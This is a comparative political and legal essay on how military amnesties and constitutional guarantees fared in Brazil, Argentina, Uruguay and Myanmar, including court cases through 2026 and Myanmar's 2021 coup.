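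The majority is probably right about what the government intended. Its claim that there was an agreement is weaker, because the opposition voted for something else and the families of the dead had no part in it. The argument from 1985 depends on reading the wide definition into a text that does not contain it.

The Court left revision of the amnesty to Congress. This offered the victims little, because in Brazil, as in Chile, a repeal would probably have left amnestied officers as safe from prosecution as before.

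### Fifty-three prosecutions and no final conviction

In November 2010 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Brazil could not use the amnesty to block investigation and punishment. The case concerned the army's destruction of a guerrilla group in the Araguaia region of the Amazon. Federal prosecutors then had conflicting rulings from two courts, and they began to bring charges in 2012.

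*The Federal Supreme Court's Last Chance* (Sampaio, Villas Bôas et al., 2026) reports a study by a university clinic in São Paulo and the human-rights group Conectas. The study found that prosecutors filed 53 cases against 72 agents between 2012 and 2022 for killings, torture and disappearances. Trial judges convicted in two cases, but higher courts overturned both, and none of the 53 has ended in a final conviction. In at least 32, judges dismissed the charges directly on the basis of the amnesty, nearly always citing the 2010 ruling.

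The passage of time explains much of the rest. The study identified 139 agents as involved in the crimes, and at least 96 of them had died without any court judging what they did. An officer who was 25 in 1974 would be 77 in 2026. Prosecutors' inquiry into the case of Eduardo Leite, a guerrilla whom agents tortured for 109 days before he died in 1970, failed in 2012 because the time limit for prosecution had passed. It failed again later because the suspects were dead, very old or impossible to find.

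### The cases now before the Court

The legal argument that got around Chile's amnesty has reached Brazil's Supreme Court as Theme 1369. A "theme" is a question the Court takes from one appeal and answers for every similar case in the country. Here the question is whether the amnesty can cover hiding a body, a continuing crime, when the hiding began before the law and continued after it.

The appeal comes from Araguaia. According to Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet, prosecutors in 2015 charged one army officer, Lício Maciel, with ambushing and killing three opponents of the regime and concealing their remains, and another, Sebastião Curió, with helping to hide the bodies between 1974 and 1976. Curió died in 2022. The Court joined a second appeal, about a kidnapping, to the first.

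In February 2026 Dino, the rapporteur (the justice who prepares the case and votes first), voted to exclude continuing crimes from the amnesty. He argued, as Chile's Supreme Court accepted in 1999, that such crimes continue past the amnesty's closing date. He added that a law can forgive what people have already done, but that extending it to their later acts would give them a "credit" for future crimes. The Court could accept his argument without overruling its 2010 decision, which did not address continuing crimes.

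Dino's solution would cover only some of the victims. Brazil's truth commission, which reported in 2014, listed 434 dead and disappeared, of whom 210 were still missing. The amnesty would stand for the other 224 and for everyone who survived torture. His solution might not cover all of the 210 either. The penal code punishes anyone who destroys, removes or conceals a corpse, but according to a legal commentary that Dino cites, the offence is a continuing one only when the body is concealed. Witnesses have described soldiers digging up and burning remains in Araguaia in the 1970s. A defence lawyer could argue that the burning destroyed those bodies, so the crime ended then and the amnesty covers it.

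Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended the case by asking for more time to study it. He is also the rapporteur of Themes 1374, 1375 and 1376, which Sampaio and colleagues describe as broader because they concern whether the amnesty can cover any serious human-rights violation of the period. One of these appeals is about Rubens Paiva, a former congressman who disappeared after soldiers took him from his home in 1971. According to Congresso em Foco's *STF analisará se Lei da Anistia vale para o caso Rubens Paiva*, when the Court accepted the appeals in 2025, Moraes agreed with Dino that the 2010 ruling had left open the question of continuing crimes.

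In a further case, ADPF 320, filed in 2014, the left-wing party PSOL asks the Court to make Brazil comply with the Inter-American judgment on Araguaia. Völkerrechtsblog's *Amnesty or Accountability?* (2026) argues that only a ruling on compliance would resolve the conflict with international law, because an exception for continuing crimes lets a few prosecutions go ahead but leaves that conflict in place. That is true, but the exception's limited effect is also a reason to expect the Court to prefer it.

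The judgment was still pending in mid-July, and there is no sign that it has resumed since. According to *STF fecha ano com ações sobre Marco da Internet* (Mendes and Maia, 2026), the main cases on the Court's December agenda are about internet regulation, an unrelated amnesty for political parties, congressional budget amendments and consultation with indigenous peoples. In January, at least ten other appeals in the Supreme Court and sixteen in lower courts were waiting for the judgment. The delay has some of the same effect as the amnesty, because the accused are dying before they can be tried.

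### Why Brazil's army kept more influence than Chile's

The military's main gain from the 1988 constitution was Article 142. It places the armed forces under the president's supreme authority and gives them the task of defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, at the request of any of those powers, guaranteeing law and order. Army leaders had lobbied the constituent assembly hard to keep a domestic role.

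Some conservative jurists, the best known being Ives Gandra Martins, read Article 142 as giving the armed forces a right to step in when the branches of government clash. They call this a "moderating power", after the emperor's authority over the other powers in the constitution of 1824. The reading is legally weak, because the armed forces are under the president's authority and so cannot be neutral between the president and the courts. Their duty to guarantee the constitutional powers is also an odd basis for overriding one of them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the reading in April 2024. By then protesters had spent years outside barracks with banners calling for intervention under Article 142.

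The armed forces have had other privileges. Each service had its own minister in the cabinet until 1999, when President Fernando Henrique Cardoso created a civilian-led defence ministry. Officers hold ten of the fifteen seats on the highest military court, and a 2017 law moved more cases of soldiers killing civilians to military courts. Still, Brazilian presidents could always dismiss commanders, which Chilean presidents could not do until 2005. Jair Bolsonaro replaced all three service commanders in 2021, and Lula dismissed the head of the army in January 2023.

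Chile's army lost its political role anyway, while Brazil's regained one. In April 2018, the night before the Supreme Court decided whether Lula could stay out of prison during his appeals, the army's commander, Eduardo Villas Bôas, wrote on Twitter that the army, like all good citizens, rejected impunity. The Court ruled against Lula by six votes to five, though nobody can show that the message changed a vote. No Chilean commander of that decade would have sent such a message. Bolsonaro, a former army captain, won the presidency that October with a retired general as his running mate, and by 2020 more than 6,000 military personnel held civilian posts in his government.

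Part of the explanation may be that the Chilean military's privileges were easy to see. Reformers could list the appointed senators and the protected commanders, and campaign for years to remove them. In Brazil reformers had little to repeal, and the army's influence grew through the decisions of elected presidents, who repeatedly used troops for policing under Article 142. In 2018 President Michel Temer put General Walter Braga Netto in charge of public security in the state of Rio de Janeiro, and four years later Braga Netto was Bolsonaro's candidate for vice-president.

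The lack of trials may also help explain why the amnesty has lasted. Gallagher credits Chile's trials with helping to bring the army there under civilian control, but Brazil's army never had to accept a verdict.

But Chile also had far more crimes to try. Its official count of killings and disappearances is 3,197, in a country with about a tenth of Brazil's population, so its regime killed nearly eighty times as many people per head as Brazil's. Far more Chileans had lost a relative and had reason to press for trials, and the continuing-crime argument applied to many more cases. Brazil's lower toll probably helped the amnesty survive. It also made it easier for officers to keep expressing pride in the regime publicly, whatever the courts did.

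### Did impunity encourage the coup plot?

Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Lula by less than two percentage points. His supporters camped outside army bases, and he and the service commanders discussed a draft decree that would have let him overturn the result. According to prosecutors, the plans included killing Lula. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, a crowd stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court.

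Sampaio and colleagues call it "no coincidence" that proposals to pardon the plotters followed. They think that decades without punishment built an institutional culture in which attacks on the constitution had no proportionate consequences, but they do not test this claim.

Brazil's older history gives the idea some support. In 1956 air force officers led by Major Haroldo Veloso rebelled against President Juscelino Kubitschek, who had them amnestied within weeks. Veloso joined a second air force revolt in 1959. It failed, and a 1961 amnesty covered that revolt too. A long sentence deters a plotter much less if he believes there is an even chance that Congress will pardon him within a few years.

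The 1979 law is a less direct lesson. It protected people who had tortured and killed for a government in power, and it covers nothing after August 1979, so anyone planning a coup in 2022 could only hope for a new amnesty.

The commanders' behaviour also counts against a simple version of the claim. The heads of the army and the air force later testified that they had refused to take part, while prosecutors said that the navy's commander, Almir Garnier, offered his troops. All three had made their careers under the same amnesty, so it cannot explain why they chose differently. Bolsonaro's thousands of military appointments seem a more direct cause, since they gave many officers a personal interest in keeping him in office.

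Some of the military's anger came from attempts at accountability. Officers resented the truth commission, which named 377 people as responsible for the regime's crimes, and Villas Bôas later described it as a betrayal. A defender of the amnesty could argue that reopening the past brought the army back into politics, although the commission could only name people, not punish them.

A weaker claim is plausible. No court had ever convicted the men of the dictatorship, so Bolsonaro could praise them without legal or social consequences. In 2016 he dedicated his vote to impeach President Dilma Rousseff, a former political prisoner who had been tortured, to Colonel Carlos Brilhante Ustra, who had run a torture centre in São Paulo. Such praise probably made a coup easier to imagine, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

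### The convictions of 2025

On 11 September 2025 a five-member panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and seven others by four votes to one. It sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months, and Braga Netto, Garnier and two other generals who had served as ministers, Augusto Heleno and Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, to between 19 and 26 years. Bolsonaro is the first former president of Brazil to be convicted of attempting a coup (Associated Press, *Brazil's Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's 27-year sentence*, 2026). No Brazilian general had previously gone to prison for attempting a coup.

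Critics reasonably object that Moraes led the case even though, according to the prosecution, the plotters had also planned to kill him. Luiz Fux, the dissenting justice, thought the panel had no jurisdiction and voted to acquit Bolsonaro. The United States imposed tariffs and sanctions in protest.

The army took no action even though Braga Netto had been in custody since December 2024. This suggests that the officers' power to protect their own had shrunk more than the amnesty's survival implied. The amnesty outlasted the military threat that once backed it, mainly because judges kept applying it.

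### The law that shortened the sentences

Bolsonaro's allies in Congress wanted an amnesty but settled for a lesser measure, Law 15,402, which Brazilians call the Dosimetry Law after the legal term for calculating a sentence. It passed both houses in December 2025, and Lula vetoed it on 8 January 2026, the third anniversary of the riot. Pugliesi (2026) reports in *STF forma maioria pela Dosimetria que beneficia Bolsonaro* that Congress overrode the veto on 30 April, that the law took effect in May, and that Moraes then stopped judges from applying it to people convicted by the Supreme Court until the Court had reviewed it.

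The law changes two calculations. Bolsonaro's 27 years and three months are the sum of five sentences, including eight years and two months for the attempted coup and six and a half years for the attempted violent abolition of the democratic rule of law. When someone commits those two crimes in a single context, the court now takes the longer sentence and increases it by a sixth to a half. In certain circumstances the law also lowers the share of the term a prisoner must serve before moving to the semi-open regime, which allows work outside by day, from a quarter to a sixth. If both changes applied to him in full, the result would be roughly as follows.

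| | Old rules | New rules, smallest increase | New rules, largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two crimes together | 14 years 8 months | 9 years 6 months | 12 years 3 months |
| Whole sentence | 27 years 3 months | 22 years 1 month | 24 years 10 months |
| Time before the semi-open regime | 6 years 10 months | 3 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months |

Most of the gain comes from the second change. Prisoners can shorten these periods further through work and study, and his lawyers hope for a move in 2028. He is currently serving his sentence at home because of his health.

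Four lawsuits challenged the law. The attorney general's office (AGU), representing the government, argued that it gave special leniency to crimes that the constitution singles out for severe treatment. The justices began voting online on 4 December 2026. By 6 December, six of the ten had voted to uphold the law and none had voted against it. The six were Moraes, Dias Toffoli, Gilmar Mendes, Cristiano Zanin, Kassio Nunes Marques and Dino. Until voting closes on 15 December, any justice can change position or ask for a delay.

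The majority kept some discretion over how to apply the law. Dino wants judges to examine each person's conduct before granting the law's reduction for crimes committed in a crowd. Moraes accepts that Congress may change sentencing rules, but said a court could still add the two sentences together if the defendant committed the crimes through separate acts. It therefore remains unclear how much Bolsonaro will gain, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026). More than 450 other people could benefit.

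Sóstenes Cavalcante, who leads Bolsonaro's party in the lower house, said the party was no longer interested in shorter sentences because most of the prisoners who would benefit had nearly finished their time in closed prison (Prado, 2026, *STF começa hoje a julgar dosimetria*). The party now wants an amnesty for all of them. Moraes said in his vote that such an amnesty would be unconstitutional. *Moraes e Nunes Marques divergem sobre anistia a condenados*, in Correio do Povo, reports that Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro appointed, disagrees.

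The 2010 ruling would do little to support a new amnesty, because the majority relied on the fact that the old one predated the 1988 constitution. A closer precedent is from May 2023, when the Court annulled Bolsonaro's pardon of Daniel Silveira, a congressman convicted of threatening its justices.

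## Why did Argentina's amnesty fall at once and Uruguay's slowly?

When Argentina's generals left office in December 1983, they had much less to bargain with than Brazil's or Chile's. Uruguay's generals, who left in March 1985, were somewhere in between. They had not lost a war, as Argentina's had, but voters had rejected their proposed constitution in 1980. On leaving, Argentina's officers got roughly nothing and Uruguay's got something modest, as we would expect if exit guarantees depended only on an army's strength. Yet in December 1986, long after both handovers, the two parliaments passed laws within two days of each other that limited the trials of officers.

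### The junta's amnesty of 1983

Argentina's last junta issued its amnesty in September 1983, five weeks before the election. It covered crimes that guerrillas and the forces fighting them committed between May 1973 and June 1982.

The two main candidates disagreed about whether a new government could undo the amnesty. Ítalo Luder, the Peronist, thought repeal would come too late, because officers could still claim the benefit of the milder law, as in Chile. Raúl Alfonsín promised to annul the amnesty, treating it as void from the start, so that nobody had ever benefited from it. He won with 52 percent of the vote, and in December Congress declared the law null. Supporters of annulment argued that people who had seized power by force could not forgive their own crimes.

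The junta seems to have doubted its amnesty too. In October 1983 it secretly ordered the destruction of records about its prisoners, which could protect officers even if judges did not uphold the amnesty. The missing records have hindered investigators ever since.

### Trials that outgrew the president's plan

Argentina's truth commission documented 8,961 disappearances, and human-rights groups put the number at 30,000. Alfonsín never meant to try everyone involved. He distinguished between the officers who gave the orders, those who exceeded their orders and those who only obeyed, and he wanted to spare the last group. He also gave the armed forces' own court the first chance to judge the commanders.

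Both parts of the plan failed. Congress added that obedience could not excuse "atrocious or aberrant" acts, which described much of what junior officers had done. The military court reported in 1984 that it found nothing wrong with the commanders' orders. A civilian appeal court in Buenos Aires took over, heard more than 800 witnesses in 1985, and convicted five of the nine commanders. General Jorge Videla and Admiral Emilio Massera received life sentences. The verdict might have ended the prosecutions, but the judges also called for investigations of the officers below the commanders, which led to many more cases.

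### Concessions won after the exit

Alfonsín's government tried to stop this with the Full Stop Law of December 1986, which gave prosecutors and judges sixty days to bring cases against suspects. The deadline had the opposite effect at first. Victims' lawyers and judges hurried to meet it, and hundreds of new cases opened in two months, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice's brief *Country case studies on the use of pardons* (2008).

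In April 1987 Major Ernesto Barreiro refused to answer a judge's summons about torture in Córdoba and took refuge in a barracks. Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico then seized the infantry school at Campo de Mayo, outside Buenos Aires. Huge crowds came out to support the government, but the troops ordered to put down the revolt never attacked. On Easter Sunday Alfonsín flew to the base and the rebels gave up. He denied making a deal with them.

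Within two months Congress passed the Due Obedience Law. It required courts to presume, whatever the evidence, that any officer or soldier who had not commanded a large area of the country had acted under orders he could not question. The Supreme Court upheld the law that year.

The rebels probably hastened and widened a law that Alfonsín already wanted, rather than forcing it on him. He had announced before the revolt that he would limit trials by rank. The Senate extended the law to colonels and many generals, whom his bill had left out. But his earlier attempts to protect men who obeyed orders had failed in Congress and the courts, and this one passed only after the army had shown that it would not fire on the rebels.

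Officers rebelled again in January and December 1988. Carlos Menem, the Peronist who succeeded Alfonsín in 1989, pardoned the rebels that October, along with former guerrillas and officers who still faced trial. At the end of 1990 he pardoned Videla and the other convicted commanders. ICTJ estimates that the two laws and the pardons together benefited about 1,180 people accused of abuses.

President Menem seems to have granted the 1990 pardons to secure the army's obedience at no expense to the treasury, since he also cut military spending heavily and ended conscription in 1994. ICTJ attributes these pardons to continuing military discontent, and Binder (2024), in *The Inter-American Human Rights System's/ICCAL's Impact on Transitions to Democracy*, explains those of 1989 by the danger of another coup. Military pressure is a less convincing explanation for the 1990 pardons, because when a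 last group of rebels rose in Buenos Aires on 3 December 1990, loyal troops fired on them at Menem's order and crushed the rising within a day.

The Argentine army left office with a worthless amnesty but won real protection within four years. It had lost a war and its reputation, but it still had its weapons, and the officers with the most to lose were majors and colonels with half their careers ahead of them.

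### How Argentina annulled the laws

The two laws stayed in force for more than a decade after the revolts. Congress repealed them in 1998, but the repeal was not retroactive, so the laws still protected everyone they had covered.

Neither amnesty law protected people who had stolen the babies of prisoners, and a judge had Videla arrested on such charges in 1998. Julio Simón, a policeman, was accused over the disappearance of a couple and the theft of their daughter. The laws allowed a court to try him for taking the child but not for her parents' disappearance. In March 2001 a federal judge, Gabriel Cavallo, declared both laws void in that case, ruling that Argentina's treaty obligations ranked above them.

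President Néstor Kirchner took office in May 2003 and within days retired much of the high command, which no Chilean president could have done at the time. Foreign courts were seeking the extradition of Argentine officers, who might have been tried in Spain if they were not tried at home. In August Congress annulled the two laws, as it had annulled the junta's amnesty twenty years earlier. Kirchner also pushed for changes in the Supreme Court, where several justices from the Menem years resigned or were removed. In June 2005 the Court held the laws unconstitutional by seven votes to one.

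The lone dissenter, Carlos Fayt, objected that the ruling applied harsher criminal rules retroactively. The Court had dealt with part of this objection in 2004, when it held that there is no time limit on prosecuting crimes against humanity. In 2007 it struck down a pardon, according to La Voz de San Justo's *A 50 años de la dictadura militar* (2026).

### What was agreed at the Naval Club?

Uruguay's dictatorship relied on mass imprisonment and torture more than on killing. Around two hundred Uruguayans disappeared, most of them seized in Argentina.

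In July and August 1984 the commanders met leaders of the Colorados, the left-wing Frente Amplio (Broad Front) and a small Catholic party at the Naval Club in Montevideo. The National Party (the Blancos) stayed away because its leader, Wilson Ferreira, was in a military prison. The two sides agreed on elections that November, which Ferreira could not contest. The army got a few temporary privileges, such as a say in the shortlists from which the president would pick commanders, but these soon lapsed.

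The published terms of the August 1984 agreement did not mention trials, and the civilians who took part have denied promising impunity. Those who disbelieve them point to the law that parliament passed two years later. Its first article, which Binder quotes, gives up prosecution as a consequence of "the logic of events stemming from the agreement". That wording is weak evidence, because the Blancos, who proposed the law, had a motive to blame the parties that had negotiated. Perhaps both sides avoided the subject because a clear answer either way would have ended the talks. If so, the officers left power with a hope of impunity that each party could later interpret as it liked.

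### The Expiry Law

After President Julio María Sanguinetti took office, victims filed complaints and civilian judges began summoning officers. The army's commander, General Hugo Medina, locked the summonses in his safe. As the first hearings approached and officers were expected to ignore them, parliament passed the Expiry Law on 22 December 1986. As in Argentina, the army won its protection after the handover, by refusing to obey.

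The law ended the state's power to punish crimes that soldiers and police had committed before March 1985 for political reasons or under orders. Article 3 required a judge who received a complaint to ask the president whether the law covered it, and to close the case if he said it did. Article 4 required the president to have disappearances investigated, and Sanguinetti gave that job to a military prosecutor, who found nothing.

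Opponents collected more than 600,000 signatures to force a referendum. In April 1989, voters kept the law with 57.5 percent of valid votes, although repeal won in Montevideo.

In October 2009 campaigners tried again with a constitutional amendment to annul the law. The amendment needed more than half of all votes cast and got just under 48 percent. Supporters put a slip in the envelope, but there was no slip for opposing it, so voters who forgot or had no opinion counted against it.

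### Twenty-five years of erosion

The law left the decision to the president, so later presidents could change its effect without amending it. Sanguinetti and his successor, Luis Alberto Lacalle, closed every case sent to them. Jorge Batlle, a Colorado elected in 1999, set up a commission to establish what had happened to the disappeared. In 2002 a judge charged the dictatorship's former foreign minister, Juan Carlos Blanco, a civilian whom the law did not cover.

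Tabaré Vázquez, the first president from the Frente Amplio, had promised to keep the law. After 2005 he read it narrowly, ruling that it did not cover civilians, top commanders or crimes committed in Argentina. By the second vote, former president Juan María Bordaberry faced trial and the last military president, Gregorio Álvarez, had been convicted. Eight other men were serving terms of 20 or 25 years. Some voters may therefore have thought that little of the law was left to annul.

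Six days before that vote, the Supreme Court, which had upheld the law in 1988, found the law's main articles unconstitutional, but the ruling applied to only one case. In February 2011 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in *Gelman v. Uruguay* that the law had no legal effect, regardless of what voters had decided. President José Mujica then revoked his predecessors' decisions to close cases. In October parliament restored the state's power to punish these crimes, stopped the years since 1986 from counting toward the time limit for prosecution, and classified the offences as crimes against humanity. The Frente Amplio passed this without the other main parties' support, days before the date when many lawyers thought the time limit would run out.

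In February 2013 Uruguay's Supreme Court, with one dissent, struck down the law's provisions on the time limit and crimes against humanity because they made criminal law harsher retroactively. The state could again prosecute, but every defendant could argue that the time limit had expired. Many judges have rejected that defence, holding that a time limit cannot run while the law forbids prosecution.

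In Argentina, one government with a friendly Congress and a changing Supreme Court was able to overturn the amnesty laws in two years. Uruguay's judges changed less, and its politicians had to justify ending an amnesty that voters had twice declined to overturn.

### May a majority uphold an amnesty?

The Chilean and first Argentine amnesties were self-amnesties, but elected legislators passed Uruguay's. Its opponents forced a referendum on it and lost after a free campaign. Binder ranks self-amnesties as the most problematic in origin, but says the result for victims is the same, impunity for grave crimes.

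The best argument for letting Uruguay's voters decide is that they would have borne the risk of a new dictatorship, since in 1989 nobody knew whether the army would obey the courts. Most constitutions also let a president or parliament forgive crimes, and it would be odd if the voters who give them that authority could not do the same. Sanguinetti defended his policy by arguing that "either we're going to look to the future or to the past" (quoted in *The End of Amnesty or Regional Overreach?*, 2016). One can reject his choice and still think it was Uruguay's to make. Roberto Gargarella, an Argentine constitutional theorist, has criticised the Inter-American judges for giving too little weight to the difference between a dictator's decree and a law that citizens had debated and voted on.

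The case for limiting what a majority can forgive is that a family's right to have a court examine a killing would mean little if it lapsed whenever most people found it inconvenient. The families of the disappeared were a tiny share of the electorate, so most people who voted to forgive were giving up somebody else's claim. The threat that strengthens the first argument also weakens the vote as evidence of consent, because Uruguayans who voted to keep the law in 1989 may have thought it unjust but feared the alternative.

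Defenders of the votes can reply that the law survived in 2009, when nobody feared a coup any longer. That is a fair objection to the claim that voters kept the law out of fear, but the ballot's design makes the result hard to interpret. It showed that 48 percent wanted annulment, but nobody counted how many wanted to keep the law.

If voters could not take away a victim's right to a court, the parliament of 2011 could not take away a suspect's protection against retroactive punishment. Hebert Gatto, a columnist for the Montevideo newspaper *El País*, still presses this objection. In *Delitos de lesa humanidad*, Gatto (2026) complains that treating the offences as crimes against humanity permits a breach of the rule against applying harsher criminal law to past acts. The reply is that murder was already a crime in Uruguay in 1976, and that the years for prosecuting it were lost because the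 state had closed the courts.

Whether voters can waive prosecution depends largely on whether it belongs to the public or to the victim. If it belongs to the public, the public can waive it, and this seems right about punishment, since an electorate that may shorten other sentences may shorten these. It is much harder to see how a majority could stop a judge from asking where a body is buried. Article 4 of Uruguay's Expiry Law partly conceded this by requiring the government to investigate disappearances, and voters left that duty in place in 1989. For more than a decade no government seriously carried it out, so the families did not get even the investigations the majority had left them.

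### The trials in 2025 and 2026

Argentine courts had convicted 1,245 people and acquitted 250 by 16 June 2026, according to *Estado actual del proceso de juzgamiento de crímenes contra la humanidad* (2026), the count kept by the country's specialist prosecutors, the Procuraduría de Crímenes contra la Humanidad. Another 1,261 suspects had died before any verdict.

The prosecutions are slowing. The prosecutors' *Informe estadístico sobre el estado de las causas* (2025) reports that the average time from the request for trial to the last Supreme Court ruling is six years and two months, five months longer than a year before. Of the people who received a first verdict in 2025, 51 were acquitted and nine convicted, compared with 12 acquitted and 20 convicted in 2024. Two trials, in Azul and Rosario, produced 44 of the 51 acquittals, so one year's figures prove little. Some recent trials also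 add nothing to the time the convicted men will serve. APFDigital's *Mar del Plata* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a court there gave life sentences to fifteen men for crimes against 119 victims, and all fifteen already had life sentences from other trials. The trial still gave the victims a verdict, which also held ten of the men responsible for sexual crimes.

The courts have also convicted civilians. That same month the Supreme Court upheld the 2018 conviction of Pedro Müller, a former Ford executive, over kidnappings and torture at the company's plant in Pacheco. *La Corte Suprema confirmó la condena de un exdirectivo de Ford* (Rodríguez Niell, 2026) reports that Justice Carlos Rosenkrantz voted to acquit him, arguing that punishment must rest on concrete proof.

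President Javier Milei's government has criticized how Argentina remembers the dictatorship. *Trials into crimes against humanity press on amid political tensions* (Grainger, 2026) lists political pressure, slow courts and ageing suspects among the threats to the trials. The current dispute, as in Chile, is over where convicts serve their time. In August the Supreme Court ordered its forensic doctors to write a protocol for deciding who is too ill for prison. According to *La Corte busca ordenar criterios para otorgar prisión domiciliaria* (Agretti, 2026), the court wanted to reduce differences between medical assessments. The issue also arises in corruption cases.

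Two justices approved the protocol in November, with the third absent. *Posible beneficio para represores* (Greco, 2026) reports that it could benefit convicted officers and that H.I.J.O.S., an organisation of victims' children, called it an "agreement for impunity". *La Corte buscó que pasara bajo el radar su guiño* (Bertoia, 2026) reports that military circles had been waiting for the protocol. Its direct effect on current prisoners would be small, because 440 of the 519 people in custody in June were already under house arrest, leaving at most 79 who could still move to it.

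Uruguay has far fewer convictions than Argentina. *Derechos humanos en el Uruguay* (2025), by the human-rights organisation Serpaj, says the country is still far from substantial progress after forty years of democracy. In February 2026 a Montevideo court was still issuing decisions on the death of Amelia Sanjurjo, in a file whose number dates from 1985 (*Interlocutoria Nro. 93/2026*, 2026).

Appeal courts have both upheld and overturned convictions this year. In August one confirmed the convictions of nine officers for torturing residents of San Javier in 1980 and 1984, according to la diaria's *Justicia confirmó condena a nueve militares por torturas* (2026). In November another acquitted Adi Bique, former second-in-command of an infantry battalion, whom a lower court had sentenced to 25 years for the 1976 killing of Ivo Fernández, as Méndez (2026) reported in *Justicia absolvió a un militar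 retirado condenado por el homicidio*. The prosecutor, Ricardo Perciballe, plans to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to Mayo's *Caso Ivo Fernández*.

Another Uruguayan officer, Pedro Mato, was sentenced in Brazil, where an amnesty still protects the country's own officers. In October a court there gave him 30 years for four murders committed in Argentina in the 1970s (Magni 2026, *La Justicia brasileña condenó a 30 años de cárcel al militar uruguayo*).

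## Do reserved seats in parliament keep an army from seizing power?

Argentina's and Uruguay's officers won real protection only after they had left office, by refusing to obey. Myanmar's generals wrote their protections into a constitution in 2008, three years before handing power to a nominally civilian government, and gave themselves more protection than any of the armies described so far. They seized power on 1 February 2021 even though all these protections were still in force.

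### The guarantees of 2008

Myanmar's constitution lets the commander-in-chief appoint serving officers to a quarter of the seats in parliament, and it requires the votes of more than 75 percent of all members to pass an amendment (Constitute Project, *Myanmar 2008 (rev. 2015) Subsequently amended*, English text). A full parliament has 664 members, of whom 166 are officers and 498 are elected, so an amendment takes 499 votes. Even if every elected member supported one, it would still need an officer's vote. Myanmar's officers can therefore block an amendment on their own, whereas Chile's appointed senators could block reform only in alliance with right-wing parties.

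The amendment rule is also an *entrenched clause*, a provision that is harder to change than ordinary law or impossible to change lawfully. To alter it or the clauses on appointed seats, reformers would have to win the vote in parliament and then a referendum in which more than half of all eligible voters, not just of those who turn out, vote yes.

The commander also nominates serving officers as ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, and the home ministry runs the police. The president formally appoints the commander, but only on the proposal of the National Defence and Security Council. Kudo (2021), in *Background of the Coup D'état*, points out that six of the council's eleven members are officers or people the commander has picked. One of the six is a vice-president whom the appointed officers choose.

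Section 445 of the constitution bars any proceedings against members of the former junta and its government for acts done in the course of their duties. This self-amnesty covers the men who ruled until 2011 but does not protect later commanders. A later commander has final authority over military justice while he holds the post, but loses it when he retires.

This is *military tutelage*, a system in which elected governments rule under the supervision of the armed forces.

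### What elected civilians could do

Michaels (2026), in *War by other means*, argues that Myanmar's generals never meant to leave politics, and that they wanted to keep defence and security while leaving the economy and administration to a proxy party led by retired officers, the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP). The USDP won the 2010 election, which the main opposition party, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD), boycotted. President Thein Sein, a former general, then freed political prisoners, lifted restrictions on the press and agreed ceasefires with most of the ethnic armed groups.

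The army had apparently assumed that its quarter of the seats, plus another 26 percent from a friendly party, would always produce a friendly government. But Myanmar elects its members in single-seat districts, and in 2015 the USDP won about 30 percent of the vote but less than a tenth of the contested seats. A proportional share would have been about 149 seats, which with the 166 officers makes 315, 18 short of a majority. The USDP had tried to introduce proportional representation in 2014. By Kudo's account, the speaker of the lower house, Shwe Mann, had blocked the plan, even though he led the party in practice. He had expected to become president in 2011 and may have been courting Suu Kyi.

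The NLD won that election by a landslide. The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her sons are foreign citizens, so in April 2016 her party passed an ordinary law creating the post of State Counsellor, from which she led the government. The officers objected, but with only a quarter of the seats they could not block an ordinary law. Ko Ni, the lawyer who had suggested the post, was shot dead at Yangon airport the following January.

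Her government also limited the army's power in several ways without amending the constitution. Only the president could grant martial law, and the government refused a request for it in Rakhine State, where the army was fighting a rebel group. It never called the National Defence and Security Council, so the army could not use its majority there. In 2018 it also took over the General Administration Department, whose 36,000 officials run the country's districts and townships, from the army-controlled home ministry. Michaels thinks the army gave the department up willingly, but Barany (2021), in *Burmese Generals Counter Electoral Defeat with Coup d'État*, calls it an appreciable loss and suspects that the top officers were divided over it.

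Civilians had no say over military operations. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Suu Kyi probably would not have stopped the campaign even if she could have, since it was popular at home and she defended the country against the charge of genocide at the International Court of Justice in 2019.

In March 2020 the NLD tried to amend the constitution. Its main proposal would have cut the officers' share of seats in stages, to 15 percent after the 2020 election, 10 percent after 2025 and 5 percent after 2030. The officers blocked it. ConstitutionNet's *Myanmar 2008 Constitution Amendment Proposals and Voting Results of Union Parliament* (2020) records the votes on lesser clauses, which needed no referendum. Some examples:

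| Proposal | Proposed by | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who become national ministers must leave the army | NLD | 413 |
| The president need not consult the commander before removing a military minister | NLD | 413 |
| The president may grant amnesties without the security council's recommendation | NLD | 403 |
| Regional parliaments choose their own chief ministers | USDP | 239 |
| Regional ministers answer only to their chief minister | Army | 229 |
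| Shorter wording on how chief ministers pick regional ministers | NLD and army | 591 |

Of these, only the last passed, and it merely removed redundant words.

### Why a protected army took power

*The Root Causes of Myanmar's Coup Go Deeper* (Ye Myo Hein, 2022) reports that the NLD won 396 of the 476 contested seats in November 2020 and the USDP won 33. The army at first called the election a success, then alleged 8.6 million irregularities in the voter lists. It demanded a special session of parliament and later a meeting of the security council, and the government refused both. *The 2021 Military Coup* (2023) reports that at four in the afternoon on 31 January, the commander, Min Aung Hlaing, gave the order to stop the new parliament from meeting.

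The constitution lets the commander take over all state power in an emergency, but only the president can declare one. Soldiers therefore arrested President Win Myint, and Vice-President Myint Swe, a retired general, declared the emergency as acting president. The officers in the reserved seats had chosen him as vice-president, which gave the army someone who could sign the order.

Kudo finds the coup hard to explain as a rational act, because nothing threatened the army's status while the constitution remained in force. One explanation is that it served Min Aung Hlaing personally. He would reach 65, the age limit for his post, in July 2021, and the government had already extended his career by five years in 2016. He was widely thought to want the presidency, but the officers and the USDP together had 199 of parliament's 642 votes, 123 short of a majority. UN investigators wanted him prosecuted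 for genocide, and The Conversation's *Myanmar* notes that he had no guarantee of immunity after retirement. Later events fit this explanation. Days after the coup the junta removed the age limit for his post, and he is now president.

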